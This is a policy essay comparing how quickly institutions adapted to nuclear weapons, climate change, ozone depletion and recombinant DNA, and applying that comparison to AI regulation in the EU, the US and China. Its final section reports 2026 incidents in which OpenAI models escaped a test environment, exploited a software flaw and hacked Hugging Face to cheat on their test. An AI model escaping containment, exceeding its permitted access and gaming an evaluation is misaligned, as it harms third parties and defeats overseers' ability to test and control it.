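| IPCC first meets | 1988 | 9 | 4 before | Mandate |
| UN convention in force | 1994 | 15 | 2 | Rule, without limits |
| Kyoto Protocol and EU carbon market | 2005 | 26 | 13 | Rule, with limits |
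| First verified emissions from EU plants | 2006 | 27 | 14 | Capacity |
| British infrastructure operators report | 2011 | 32 | 19 | Integration |
| Bank of England's expectations of banks | 2019 | 40 | 27 | Integration |
| New Zealand's disclosure law | 2021 | 42 | 29 | Integration |
| British rules for large companies | 2022 | 43 | 30 | Integration |
| First reports under the EU directive | 2025 | 46 | 33 | Integration |

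The process looks even slower if measured from 1965, when a panel of scientists told President Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate by the end of the century. Britain's disclosure rules came 57 years later. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, but he expected the warming to take thousands of years and thought it would be pleasant, so it would be unfair to blame anyone for not acting on his findings.

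An earlier end point makes the process look faster. Counting to the first binding treaty gives two years, and counting to the first binding limits gives 13. Even the time to integration varies, from 19 years for British water companies to a count that is still open for American listed companies, which have no federal climate rule in effect.

Kyoto came into force 17 years after Hansen's testimony and the founding of the IPCC. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force 18 years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 25 years after. Governments were therefore about as fast to limit the danger by treaty with climate change as with nuclear weapons. This comparison can fairly be criticized because Kyoto lost the United States before it took effect and Canada in 2012, while the nuclear treaties kept nearly all their members.

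These dates show when institutions acted, not how much their actions affected the climate. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1992, though they would probably have been even higher without carbon markets and support for renewable energy. The effect of disclosure is even less certain. Carney expected better information to move money away from risky companies. But when California argued in court that Scope 3 reporting would reduce emissions, the judges found that the state had offered no evidence that it would.

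## Why the two paces differed

Institutions took several times longer to adapt to climate change than to nuclear weapons, even when both are measured between the same kinds of starting and end points. But governments agreed on treaties to limit climate change faster than on treaties to limit nuclear weapons.

The table below uses calendar years. For nuclear weapons, the warning is Einstein's letter, the demonstration is Hiroshima, and the commitment is the November 1945 call by the United States, Britain and Canada for international control. For climate change, the warning is the Charney report and the commitment is Rio. Climate change had no single demonstration, so the table uses the closest substitute, the summer of 1988, when Hansen testified to the Senate.

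| Level | Nuclear, from warning (1939) | Climate, from warning (1979) | Nuclear, from demonstration (1945) | Climate, from demonstration (1988) | Nuclear, from commitment (1945) | Climate, from commitment (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 7 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 before |
| Rule | 7 | 26 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 13 |
| Capacity | 10 | 27 | 4 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Integration | 11 | 43 | 5 | 34 | 5 | 30 |

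The nuclear end points are the Atomic Energy Act (for both mandate and rule), the detection of the first Soviet test, and Truman's adoption of NSC-68. The climate end points are the founding of the IPCC, the Kyoto Protocol's entry into force, the first verified emissions from European plants, and Britain's disclosure rules for large companies.

Institutions are usually said to have taken five years to adapt to nuclear weapons and thirty to adapt to climate change, a ratio of six. For integration, the ratio is six when counted from the commitment, almost seven from the demonstration and just under four from the warning. For capacity, it is between 2.7 and 4.5. For the mandate, there is hardly a gap, since climate change got its scientific panel nine years after the warning and the bomb got its commission after seven. If integration began in 2011, when British water companies and ports first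 reported on climate, the ratio for integration falls to between 2.9 and 4.6. Counting the years consistently therefore narrows the gap, but the response to climate change was still much slower.

The nuclear columns mostly show governments learning to make and use a weapon, while the climate columns show them trying to limit a danger. Treaties allow a fairer comparison. The first intergovernmental talks on nuclear weapons began in 1946, and a test ban came into force 17 years later and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 24 years later. Climate talks began in 1991, and the first convention came into force three years later and the Kyoto limits 14 years later. However, the 1946 talks collapsed, and the later nuclear treaties came out of new ones. Counted from 1958, when the efforts that led to them began, the test ban took five years and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 12. Kyoto, which governments agreed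 to negotiate in 1995, took ten. By this count, the first climate convention was only two years faster than the test ban, and Kyoto only two years faster than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Governments organised to build the atomic bomb much faster than they limited the dangers of nuclear weapons or climate change, and banks and companies took decades to make climate change part of their ordinary work.

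### Focusing events

The most popular explanation is that the bomb arrived as a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that puts a problem at the top of the political agenda, and climate change did not. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon thought policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics come together, and that a disaster can prompt the change. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition to events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or show that harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

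Hiroshima fits this definition about as well as any event could. A solution was also ready, because the War Department's lawyers had already drafted a bill. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 did not fit, partly because experts expected a pandemic and it did not strike in one place. Climate change fits even less well, because most of what people know about it comes from measurements scientists have gathered over decades.

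Some events change policy. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. But school shootings in the United States get enormous attention and seldom lead to new policy, as rival groups rush to promote their own account of the problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda. Getting onto the agenda comes before the first of the four levels.

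The broadest test gives this explanation little support. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries that had scored their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. They checked whether countries that had more frequent or more severe disasters than usual between 2007 and 2011 improved their scores more by 2015. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan, for example, both had far more disaster deaths than their 30-year average, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements and Japan almost none.

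The study is limited because governments scored themselves, the period was short, and earthquakes and floods are familiar dangers for which many countries already had institutions. A new danger may shock governments more than a familiar one. Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that a big enough climate disaster would have made institutions adapt as fast as they did to nuclear weapons. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent a career persuading businesses to care about climate change, points to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistan floods of 2022, neither of which brought change in proportion to the problem. It borrows the writer Roman Krznaric's view that a crisis brings such change only when it coincides with a disruptive movement and with ideas that can replace the old ones.

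After the bombings in 1945, the United States had a movement of angry physicists and a supply of ideas, and it got the Atomic Energy Act. The same conditions did not produce international control. Hiroshima can therefore help to explain why governments acted at all, but not why they acted faster on the weapon than on limiting it.

### Who owned the technology

In 1945 the US government owned the bombs and the factories that made them. Congress had to decide which officials would run them, but it didn't have to buy out owners or persuade businesses to change. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from billions of engines, boilers, farms and forests, most of them privately owned. Even the European carbon market, designed for the largest sources, covered less than half of the EU's carbon dioxide emissions.

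Ownership may explain why the American law passed within a year, but it slows agreement on limits. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) argues that when a few states hold most of a technology, they see mainly its benefits while other states see mainly its drawbacks, so the two groups want different rules. For instance, nuclear-armed states tend to oppose disarmament initiatives that non-nuclear states support.

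State ownership has not made climate policy fast. Governments own many of the world's largest emitters, including most of China's big power companies and the national oil companies of the Gulf, and those governments were not the first to limit emissions. In Britain, after the Windscale fire, Parliament required licences for private reactors but exempted the state authority that had run Windscale. A government that owns a technology can change course on its own, but it has the same reasons not to as a private owner.

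### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* describes how he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test the theory that industries capture their regulators. The resulting book, published in 1980, has his fullest account of this classification.

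| | Costs spread widely | Costs fall on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread widely** | Majoritarian politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Benefits go to a few** | Client politics | Interest-group politics |

Taxpayers in general paid for the American bomb, and most believed it protected them, so its politics were majoritarian. Once the programme was large, the armed services, laboratories and contractors also gained directly, which added some client politics, the type with the least organised opposition. Limits on emissions are a case of entrepreneurial politics, because everyone benefits a little while coal, oil and steel companies pay a lot. Somebody therefore has to mobilise a public that barely notices the issue. The legal scholar Coglianese explains the imbalance with two older ideas, that voters have little reason to study policy proposals and that a few firms with large stakes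 can organise much more easily than millions of people with small ones.

*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) stresses that Wilson was classifying changes in policy, so nuclear weapons do not have to belong to one type. Locks on the weapons in Europe, a test ban and a separate reactor regulator each gave everybody a small benefit and put a definite burden on the military, the weapons laboratories or the reactor builders. They were entrepreneurial politics, like limits on emissions, and they were also slow. Climate disclosure is closer to interest-group politics, with large investors on one side and the companies that have to report on the other. The long fight over the SEC's rule, and the campaign to repeal it after a change of government, are what one would expect from that type.

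*A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* warns that the typology is not a robust theory for predicting outcomes, and there are plenty of exceptions. Entrepreneurial politics can succeed quickly, as it did when Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act in 1970. Climate costs do not always fall on a few companies. France dropped a planned fuel tax increase in December 2018 after weeks of protests by drivers. It is also easy to assign a policy to a category after its outcome is known. Still, this explanation best accounts for the split within the nuclear case, which the others tend to leave out.

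### Powers left over from the war

The American and Soviet bomb programmes both drew on wartime workers, money and powers, so neither government had to argue in peacetime for a huge new budget or new control over industry.

Britain had contributed scientists to the Manhattan Project but had no reactors or uranium plants of its own to convert. It passed its Atomic Energy Act only three months after the United States passed its own, but did not test a bomb until 1952. Inherited facilities seem to have sped up the growth of nuclear capacity much more than law did. These facilities also decayed quickly when nobody used them, as Lilienthal found at Los Alamos in 1947.

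Climate institutions also drew on existing bodies and powers, but on a smaller scale. Two established UN bodies, one for weather and one for the environment, set up the IPCC, which helped it start work within months. In 2019 the Bank of England told banks to manage climate risk under powers it already had. The SEC first issued climate guidance in 2010, using powers it already had in 1992. Existing powers can save an agency years once its leaders decide to use them, but for climate that decision came slowly.

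### Rivalry

Rivalry is the one explanation that directly predicts both fast armament and slow control. When one state arms for its own protection, its neighbours can't be sure of its motives, so they arm as well, and everyone ends up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It gave both superpowers a reason to hurry after 1945. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and Truman sped up work on the hydrogen bomb after the first Soviet atomic test. The dilemma also gave both sides a reason to distrust any agreement they could not check, and Zaidi and Dafoe treat this distrust as the main obstacle to the Baruch Plan.

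Rivalry does not always prevent cooperation on control. Ding (2024) points out in *Keep your enemies safer* that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. An accident or an unauthorised launch by either side could have started a war that neither wanted. Enemies can agree on such measures when each is safer if the other is careful, and the agreement gives neither an advantage.

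Rivalry also works differently for climate. No country gains security by emitting more than its neighbour, but each would like the others to bear the cost of cutting emissions. Fear of foreign competitors helped to shrink the EU's reporting law in 2026. Competition has also sped up the production of clean technology and, as with nuclear weapons, rivals have been quicker to build things than to accept limits. China makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, and installs more renewable capacity than the rest of the world combined.

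### Harm far in the future

In *Long Problems* (2024), Thomas Hale examines problems whose causes and effects span more than one generation. The people who would gain most from early action are too young to vote or not yet born, while the costs fall on current voters. Institutions also outlive the conditions they were designed for. Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) call climate change a "super wicked" problem because time is running out, the people causing it are also the ones trying to solve it, central authority is weak or missing, and governments discount the future even when they know they shouldn't.

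Carney made the same point when he said that the worst climate damage falls beyond the planning period of bankers and politicians. This fits the financial regulators particularly well, because a flood in 2060 won't affect a bank's current five-year loans.

Although nuclear war could have come on any day after 1949, Howard Schuman and his colleagues reported in 1986 that Americans saw it as a worry for the distant future and felt they could do nothing about it, while they saw inflation and unemployment as present problems. Distance in time can't explain why it took 17 years to put locks on the weapons, since an accident was possible from the day the aircraft arrived in Europe. The long horizon probably explains a good part of the delay in climate policy, but little of the delay in nuclear controls.

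### Ozone and recombinant DNA

Two cases are too few to choose among six explanations, but other cases can help rule some out. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and by 1992 governments had agreed that those countries would end almost all use by 1996.

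Institutions adapted faster to recombinant DNA. In 1973 biologists in California spliced genes from one organism into bacteria, which then copied them. Colleagues worried that such bacteria might spread disease. In July 1974 a group under the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments, and nearly all seem to have done so. About 140 people, most of them scientists, worked out safety precautions at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the American research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that anyone it funded had to follow.

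| Danger | Warning | First national rule | First international limits in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1939 | 1946, US Atomic Energy Act (7 years) | 1963, test ban (24 years) |
| Climate change | 1979 | 1990, Finland's carbon tax (11 years) | 2005, Kyoto Protocol (26 years) |
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1978, US spray-can ban (4 years) | 1989, Montreal Protocol (15 years) |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1976, NIH guidelines (3 years) | 2003, Cartagena Protocol (30 years) |

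The first national rule came within 11 years in every case, while the first international limits took at least 15. The Cartagena Protocol covers trade in living modified organisms, mostly crops, so it addresses a slightly different worry from the one in 1973. Much of the difference between a "nuclear" and a "climate" pace may therefore depend on whether one government can act alone or many must agree. These cases are famous partly because governments acted, so they may make national action look faster than it usually is. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain introduced its first rules on it in 1931.

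The DNA guidelines came about without a focusing event, since nobody had been hurt. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole must have helped the Montreal agreement, but international talks were already under way. The negotiators did not yet know whether CFCs had caused the hole, because the measurements that settled the question came out about two weeks after they signed.

State ownership was not necessary for fast action either. Private companies made CFCs, though only a couple of dozen did so worldwide. The biggest, DuPont, earned a small part of its revenue from CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes, and publicly supported international limits in 1986. Under Wilson's typology, the Montreal Protocol counts as entrepreneurial politics, which should have been slow. The size of the cost and the prospect of a profitable replacement mattered more than how many firms had to pay. Governments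 also acted although the harm was distant, since CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and the cancers they cause appear later still.

The scientists who wrote the DNA rules also had to obey them, and they wanted the pause to end. The NIH could enforce the guidelines without a new law by withdrawing grants, but companies that took no federal money could ignore them. Congress considered several bills to cover those companies in 1977 and passed none. By then many scientists thought the danger was smaller than they had feared and were lobbying against a statute. The NIH soon began to relax the guidelines.

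Across the four dangers, the best guide to how fast institutions adapted is how much the people who had to act stood to lose by acting. The military, weapons scientists and contractors gained from the Atomic Energy Commission's growth, and DuPont lost little from the end of CFCs. Coal companies, however, faced the loss of their business, and the superpowers thought they would be giving up their security. The second-best guide is whether other countries had to agree. This ranking is a judgement made in hindsight from a handful of cases, and someone who started with different cases could well rank the explanations differently.

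### Does major change need a crisis?

Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. This goes further than the theory of focusing events, which does not treat a shock as necessary. The League of Nations came out of the First World War and the United Nations out of the Second, and he credits the trenches of Ypres and Passchendaele with much of the modern taboo against chemical weapons. He accepts that swift action is sometimes possible, and gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, "arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history."

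The climate convention and the Paris Agreement are also global institutions, and neither followed a crisis on the scale of a world war. Chesterman could reply that they were not major change, since neither required any government to cut its emissions by a set amount. But if only change that follows a crisis counts as major, the claim can't be wrong. The Montreal Protocol is harder to dismiss as minor, because it set binding limits and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

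His own examples show that a crisis is not enough, and he does not claim that it is. German forces released chlorine at Ypres in 1915. Governments signed a ban on using chemical weapons in 1925, but a treaty against possessing them came into force only in 1997. The bombing of Hiroshima led to an international agency after 12 years. The League and the United Nations were set up much faster, and in both cases the victors of a war could largely write the terms. I expect a crisis to matter most when it changes who has the power to decide, and much less when it only frightens people.

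Some institutions have grown without a crisis by starting weak. Rabitz is pessimistic about this route. In his theory, early international rules are shallow because governments are uncertain about a new technology and only a few of them possess it. Both problems ease with time, but by then the industries, agencies and early rules that have formed around the technology are hard to change. The rules become more binding but not much stricter. He finds this pattern in nuclear safety. Two treaties followed within a year of the Chernobyl reactor disaster in 1986, but they covered notifying neighbours of an accident and helping afterwards. A convention on the safety of the plants themselves came only in 1994.

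The ozone treaties, by contrast, soon became stricter. Within three years, the weak Vienna convention had led to an agreement to halve CFCs, and an agreement to phase them out followed shortly after. Rabitz's own mechanism may explain why. Uncertainty fell quickly once scientists could measure the hole, and lock-in was mild because manufacturers could replace CFCs without rebuilding whole economies. Governments therefore had time to learn before they acted. Fossil fuels were already locked in when Charney's panel reported.

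### Why great powers put themselves first

The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose abstracts are collected in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against threats to humanity. His dissertation starts from securitization, the process by which leaders persuade an audience that something threatens its survival and justifies exceptional measures. "Macrosecuritization" is the same process applied to threats to humanity's survival. Because there is no world government to speak for humanity, the great powers together decide whether macrosecuritization succeeds.

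Leaders can present a danger as a threat to everybody or as a threat from a rival. Sears argues that when the second account wins, fear of the other side outweighs fear of the danger. He names three influences on which account wins: the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups pressing each account, and leaders' own beliefs. He studied the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014.

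This explains more than rivalry alone, because it accounts for why the same two superpowers could agree on germ weapons but not on the bomb. But they may have agreed on germ weapons for a simpler reason, which is that the United States was giving up little and the Soviet Union did not intend to give up anything. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, when his advisers thought such weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme.

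The evidence on leaders' beliefs is also mixed. According to Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that perhaps no American president of the last century opposed nuclear weapons more than Truman did, though politics at home and abroad severely limited what he could do about them. If so, a leader's convictions had little effect. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, observes that national security and the survival of humanity are often intertwined. Supporters of nuclear deterrence say it protects both, so the two accounts that Sears contrasts can be hard to tell apart in practice.

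*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to ask why nuclear weapons still exist. Truman was only partly persuaded that they threatened humanity, and Stalin seems never to have considered the possibility. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armies, alliances and industries depended on the weapons, which is the dilemma Collingridge described. The paper adds a second reason, which is that many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make a war far worse if deterrence failed. Deterrence is unlikely to fail in any one year, so each generation gets the benefit and passes most of the risk on to later ones.

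This makes the bomb a long-term problem like climate change, and helps explain why limits on both have come slowly. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) also treat the two together in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, and judge that no attempt to have either accepted as a threat to humanity has succeeded so far.

But lock-in can't fully explain the difference, because it implies that controls get steadily harder to adopt. Nearly all the nuclear controls came after 1960, when the weapons were already entrenched, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The nuclear powers became willing to accept limits that left each with enough weapons for deterrence. Eliminating the weapons altogether has become harder, since in 1946 it would have meant dismantling fewer than a dozen bombs.

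## Which pace fits AI

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several governments have made a body responsible for AI, and China and the European Union have binding rules in force. But regulators have few staff to enforce them, and most organisations that use AI have not yet had to change how they work. Overall, the response fits neither the nuclear pace nor the climate pace. Governments have moved fast to use AI themselves and to keep it from rivals, but slowly on rules that would cost AI companies or their customers a lot of money.

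### The record since ChatGPT

The table counts full months from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The last five rows are still to come.

| Step | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rules on generative AI services in force | August 2023 | 8 | Rule |
| Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | November 2023 | 11 | Mandate |
| EU AI Act in force | August 2024 | 20 | Rule |
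| EU duties on general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 32 | Rule |
| California's law on the most advanced models in force | January 2026 | 37 | Rule |
| European Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | August 2026 | 44 | Rule, with little capacity |
| White House accord with six companies | September 2026 | 45 | None (voluntary) |
| US Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | 46 | Mandate |
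| US Justice Department task force | November 2026 | 47 | Mandate |
| Accord companies' deadline for hiring outside auditors | December 2026 | 49 | None (voluntary) |
| Accord companies' target for board committees to meet | January 2027 | 50 | None (voluntary) |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | December 2027 | 60 | Rule, and integration if users comply |
| Illinois audits | 2028 | 61 or more | Rule |
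| EU duties for AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 68 | Rule, and integration if makers comply |

China adopted the first binding rules on the new chatbots, mostly to govern the content they produce for the public. Like the Soviet government when it issued its order of August 1945, the Chinese government had no independent legislature to persuade.

The table makes the EU look faster than it was, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The law took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. The Commission's draft had no duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added those duties during the negotiations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according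 to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 people when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Atomic Energy Commission began with more than 5,000 employees, although, unlike the EU unit, it had factories to run.

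The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the law on these models, has at least started quickly. Mätzler dates its first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. In an open letter, three civil society groups complained that the law's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about how much computing power a company has used. The Commission is well short of that capacity, since it has to ask companies how many incidents they have had.

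The duties for high-risk uses are the slowest part of the EU law. They cover, for example, software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. In July the EU moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also gave makers of products that contain AI, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, an extra year, until August 2028. According to Legal 500, lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their national authorities. The new date for high-risk uses is five years and two days after ChatGPT's release, so the EU will just miss the nuclear pace if it keeps to its timetable. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so many organisations could go on using them for years without meeting the new duties.

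The British and American safety institutes soon changed purpose. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Chesterman notes that the 2025 international summit also dropped "safety" and became a meeting on "AI Action" that many attendees thought was more like a trade show.

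### Washington and the states

The United States has no federal statute on advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. At the unveiling, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

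On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates for the accord (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By the end of December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. Four months from signing to a first review would be quick compared with the response to nuclear weapons or climate change. But a company that misses the dates breaks no law, so the accord does not count as a rule.

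Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes its task as coordinating federal work so that the United States keeps its lead. Besides Clayton, the force includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It has 120 days to report, until early 2027.

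The Justice Department is an existing body that has made AI part of its ordinary work, through a task force created by a memo of 13 October and announced on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, the task force's jobs include organising criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommending priorities and advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation." Prosecutors should, when asked, notify the task force before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. They do not appear to need its approval, but the extra step will probably slow investigations down, according to the journal.

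States have passed AI laws while Congress has not. An industry economist cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Some of these laws will not last. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law is weaker and based on giving people notice.

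The federal government is also trying to stop the states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, and the new Justice Department group has taken over its work. Congress has been less willing to block these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

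Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and if Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Some members of both parties want rules for the most advanced models. But according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers have not agreed on what a law should include, whether it should override state laws, or whether the Senate needs a new committee on AI.

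The dispute over committees is a bad sign for how quickly Congress will adapt to AI. In 1945 the Senate set up a special committee on atomic energy within three months of Hiroshima. In 2026 some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

The content of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is also unsettled. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. The original version would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let any stricter state law stand. She also wants more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end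 of November.

### Five features that affect speed

Premise 4 is that AI shares more of the relevant features of one earlier case than of the other. Zaidi and Dafoe list eleven differences between early nuclear technology and AI, or between the worlds they arrived in. Their 2021 paper is about international control, not speed, so only some of these differences matter here, and some are out of date. For example, they describe AI as more public than the bomb project, which was fair when researchers published most of their methods, but leading companies now keep much more to themselves.

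| Feature | Nuclear weapons after 1945 | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the technology | Governments | Billions of owners | A few companies |
| Economic use | Very little | Nearly everything | Growing across the economy |
| Military rivalry | Intense | Slight | Intense |
| Visible harm | Two destroyed cities | Slow damage that scientists have to measure | Break-ins by AI systems, with no mass deaths |
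| Existing agencies | Little beyond the Army's bomb project | Several, with few climate powers | Many, with partial powers |

Private companies develop AI, so a government that wants it built differently needs their consent or a law. In this respect AI is closer to fossil fuels than to nuclear weapons, but control of AI is far more concentrated. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which few companies can afford. AI companies may be more like the makers of CFCs, although those firms could sell a substitute and AI companies have none for their most advanced models. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but still oppose particular proposals.

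Private control of AI makes governments slower to build regulatory capacity as well as to write rules. The companies have most of the expertise and equipment that a regulator needs. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories whose scientists understood the bomb, but the AI Office has to hire people whom OpenAI and its competitors also want. Governments today are in a position closer to that of Britain in 1945, which had able scientists but no plants of its own.

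AI most resembles climate change in its economic use. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is already a major economic technology, whereas nuclear technology between 1943 and 1951 operated in only a few places and its economic value was uncertain. The EU's list of high-risk uses covers hiring, credit, insurance, education, policing and the courts, so dozens of separate regulators and thousands of employers have to change their routines. The money involved also creates opponents of regulation. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mainly through extra tax revenue, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI. According to the Associated Press, Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market.

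Much of the damage from AI, unlike that from climate change, happens within the period managers and officials plan for. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects applicants harms them right away, and they can complain or sue.

Military rivalry makes AI more like nuclear weapons than like climate change, but the AI rivalry may in one way be harder to contain. The superpowers accepted limits once each had enough warheads to retaliate after any attack, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which a country would have enough AI. They also think nuclear tests and missiles were easier than AI to check from outside, and that governments could control nuclear supplies with little disruption to industry. These differences suggest that a treaty between the United States and China could take longer than the 18 years governments needed for a nuclear test ban. According to Uuk, European Commission President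 Ursula von der Leyen has said that Trump's losses in Congress are a chance to discuss global rules, but that agreement would take time.

Zaidi and Dafoe's one reason for optimism was that the superpowers of the 1940s had incompatible economic systems and more to fight over than today's great powers. That judgement looks weaker now that members of both US parties want to permanently ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

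Existing agencies also affect how fast institutions can adapt to AI, though they are not on Zaidi and Dafoe's list. Chesterman argues that AI mostly speeds up or alters activities that existing law covers, so courts and regulators can deal with biased or unsafe systems by applying human rights and product liability law. The Justice Department needed only a memo to set up its task force. But many agencies and committees have a claim to authority over AI, and they can obstruct each other, as the House committee leaders are doing.

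In the earlier cases, the best guides to the pace of adaptation were what the people who had to act stood to lose and whether other countries had to agree, so counting the features that point each way would not settle premise 4. By those tests, AI looks like nuclear weapons when a government wants to use it, because its armed forces gain and no other country has to agree. It looks like climate change when a government wants to limit it, because a few very rich companies would bear the cost and each country fears that its rivals will carry on.

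### The 2026 incidents as focusing events

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Stan calls it the first documented case of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaping its test environment and attacking another company's working systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents in the following months, some involving European systems.

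The incidents fit only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The first was sudden and unprecedented, it showed that worse harm was possible, and the public and most officials learned of it at about the same time. But the attack damaged computer systems, not people, and few outside the industry had heard of the victim. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote that the accident risks of AI could seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic, and that future technologies might not produce visceral harm before governments tried to control them. The incidents made the risks less theoretical, but there was nothing to photograph like the destruction in Hiroshima.

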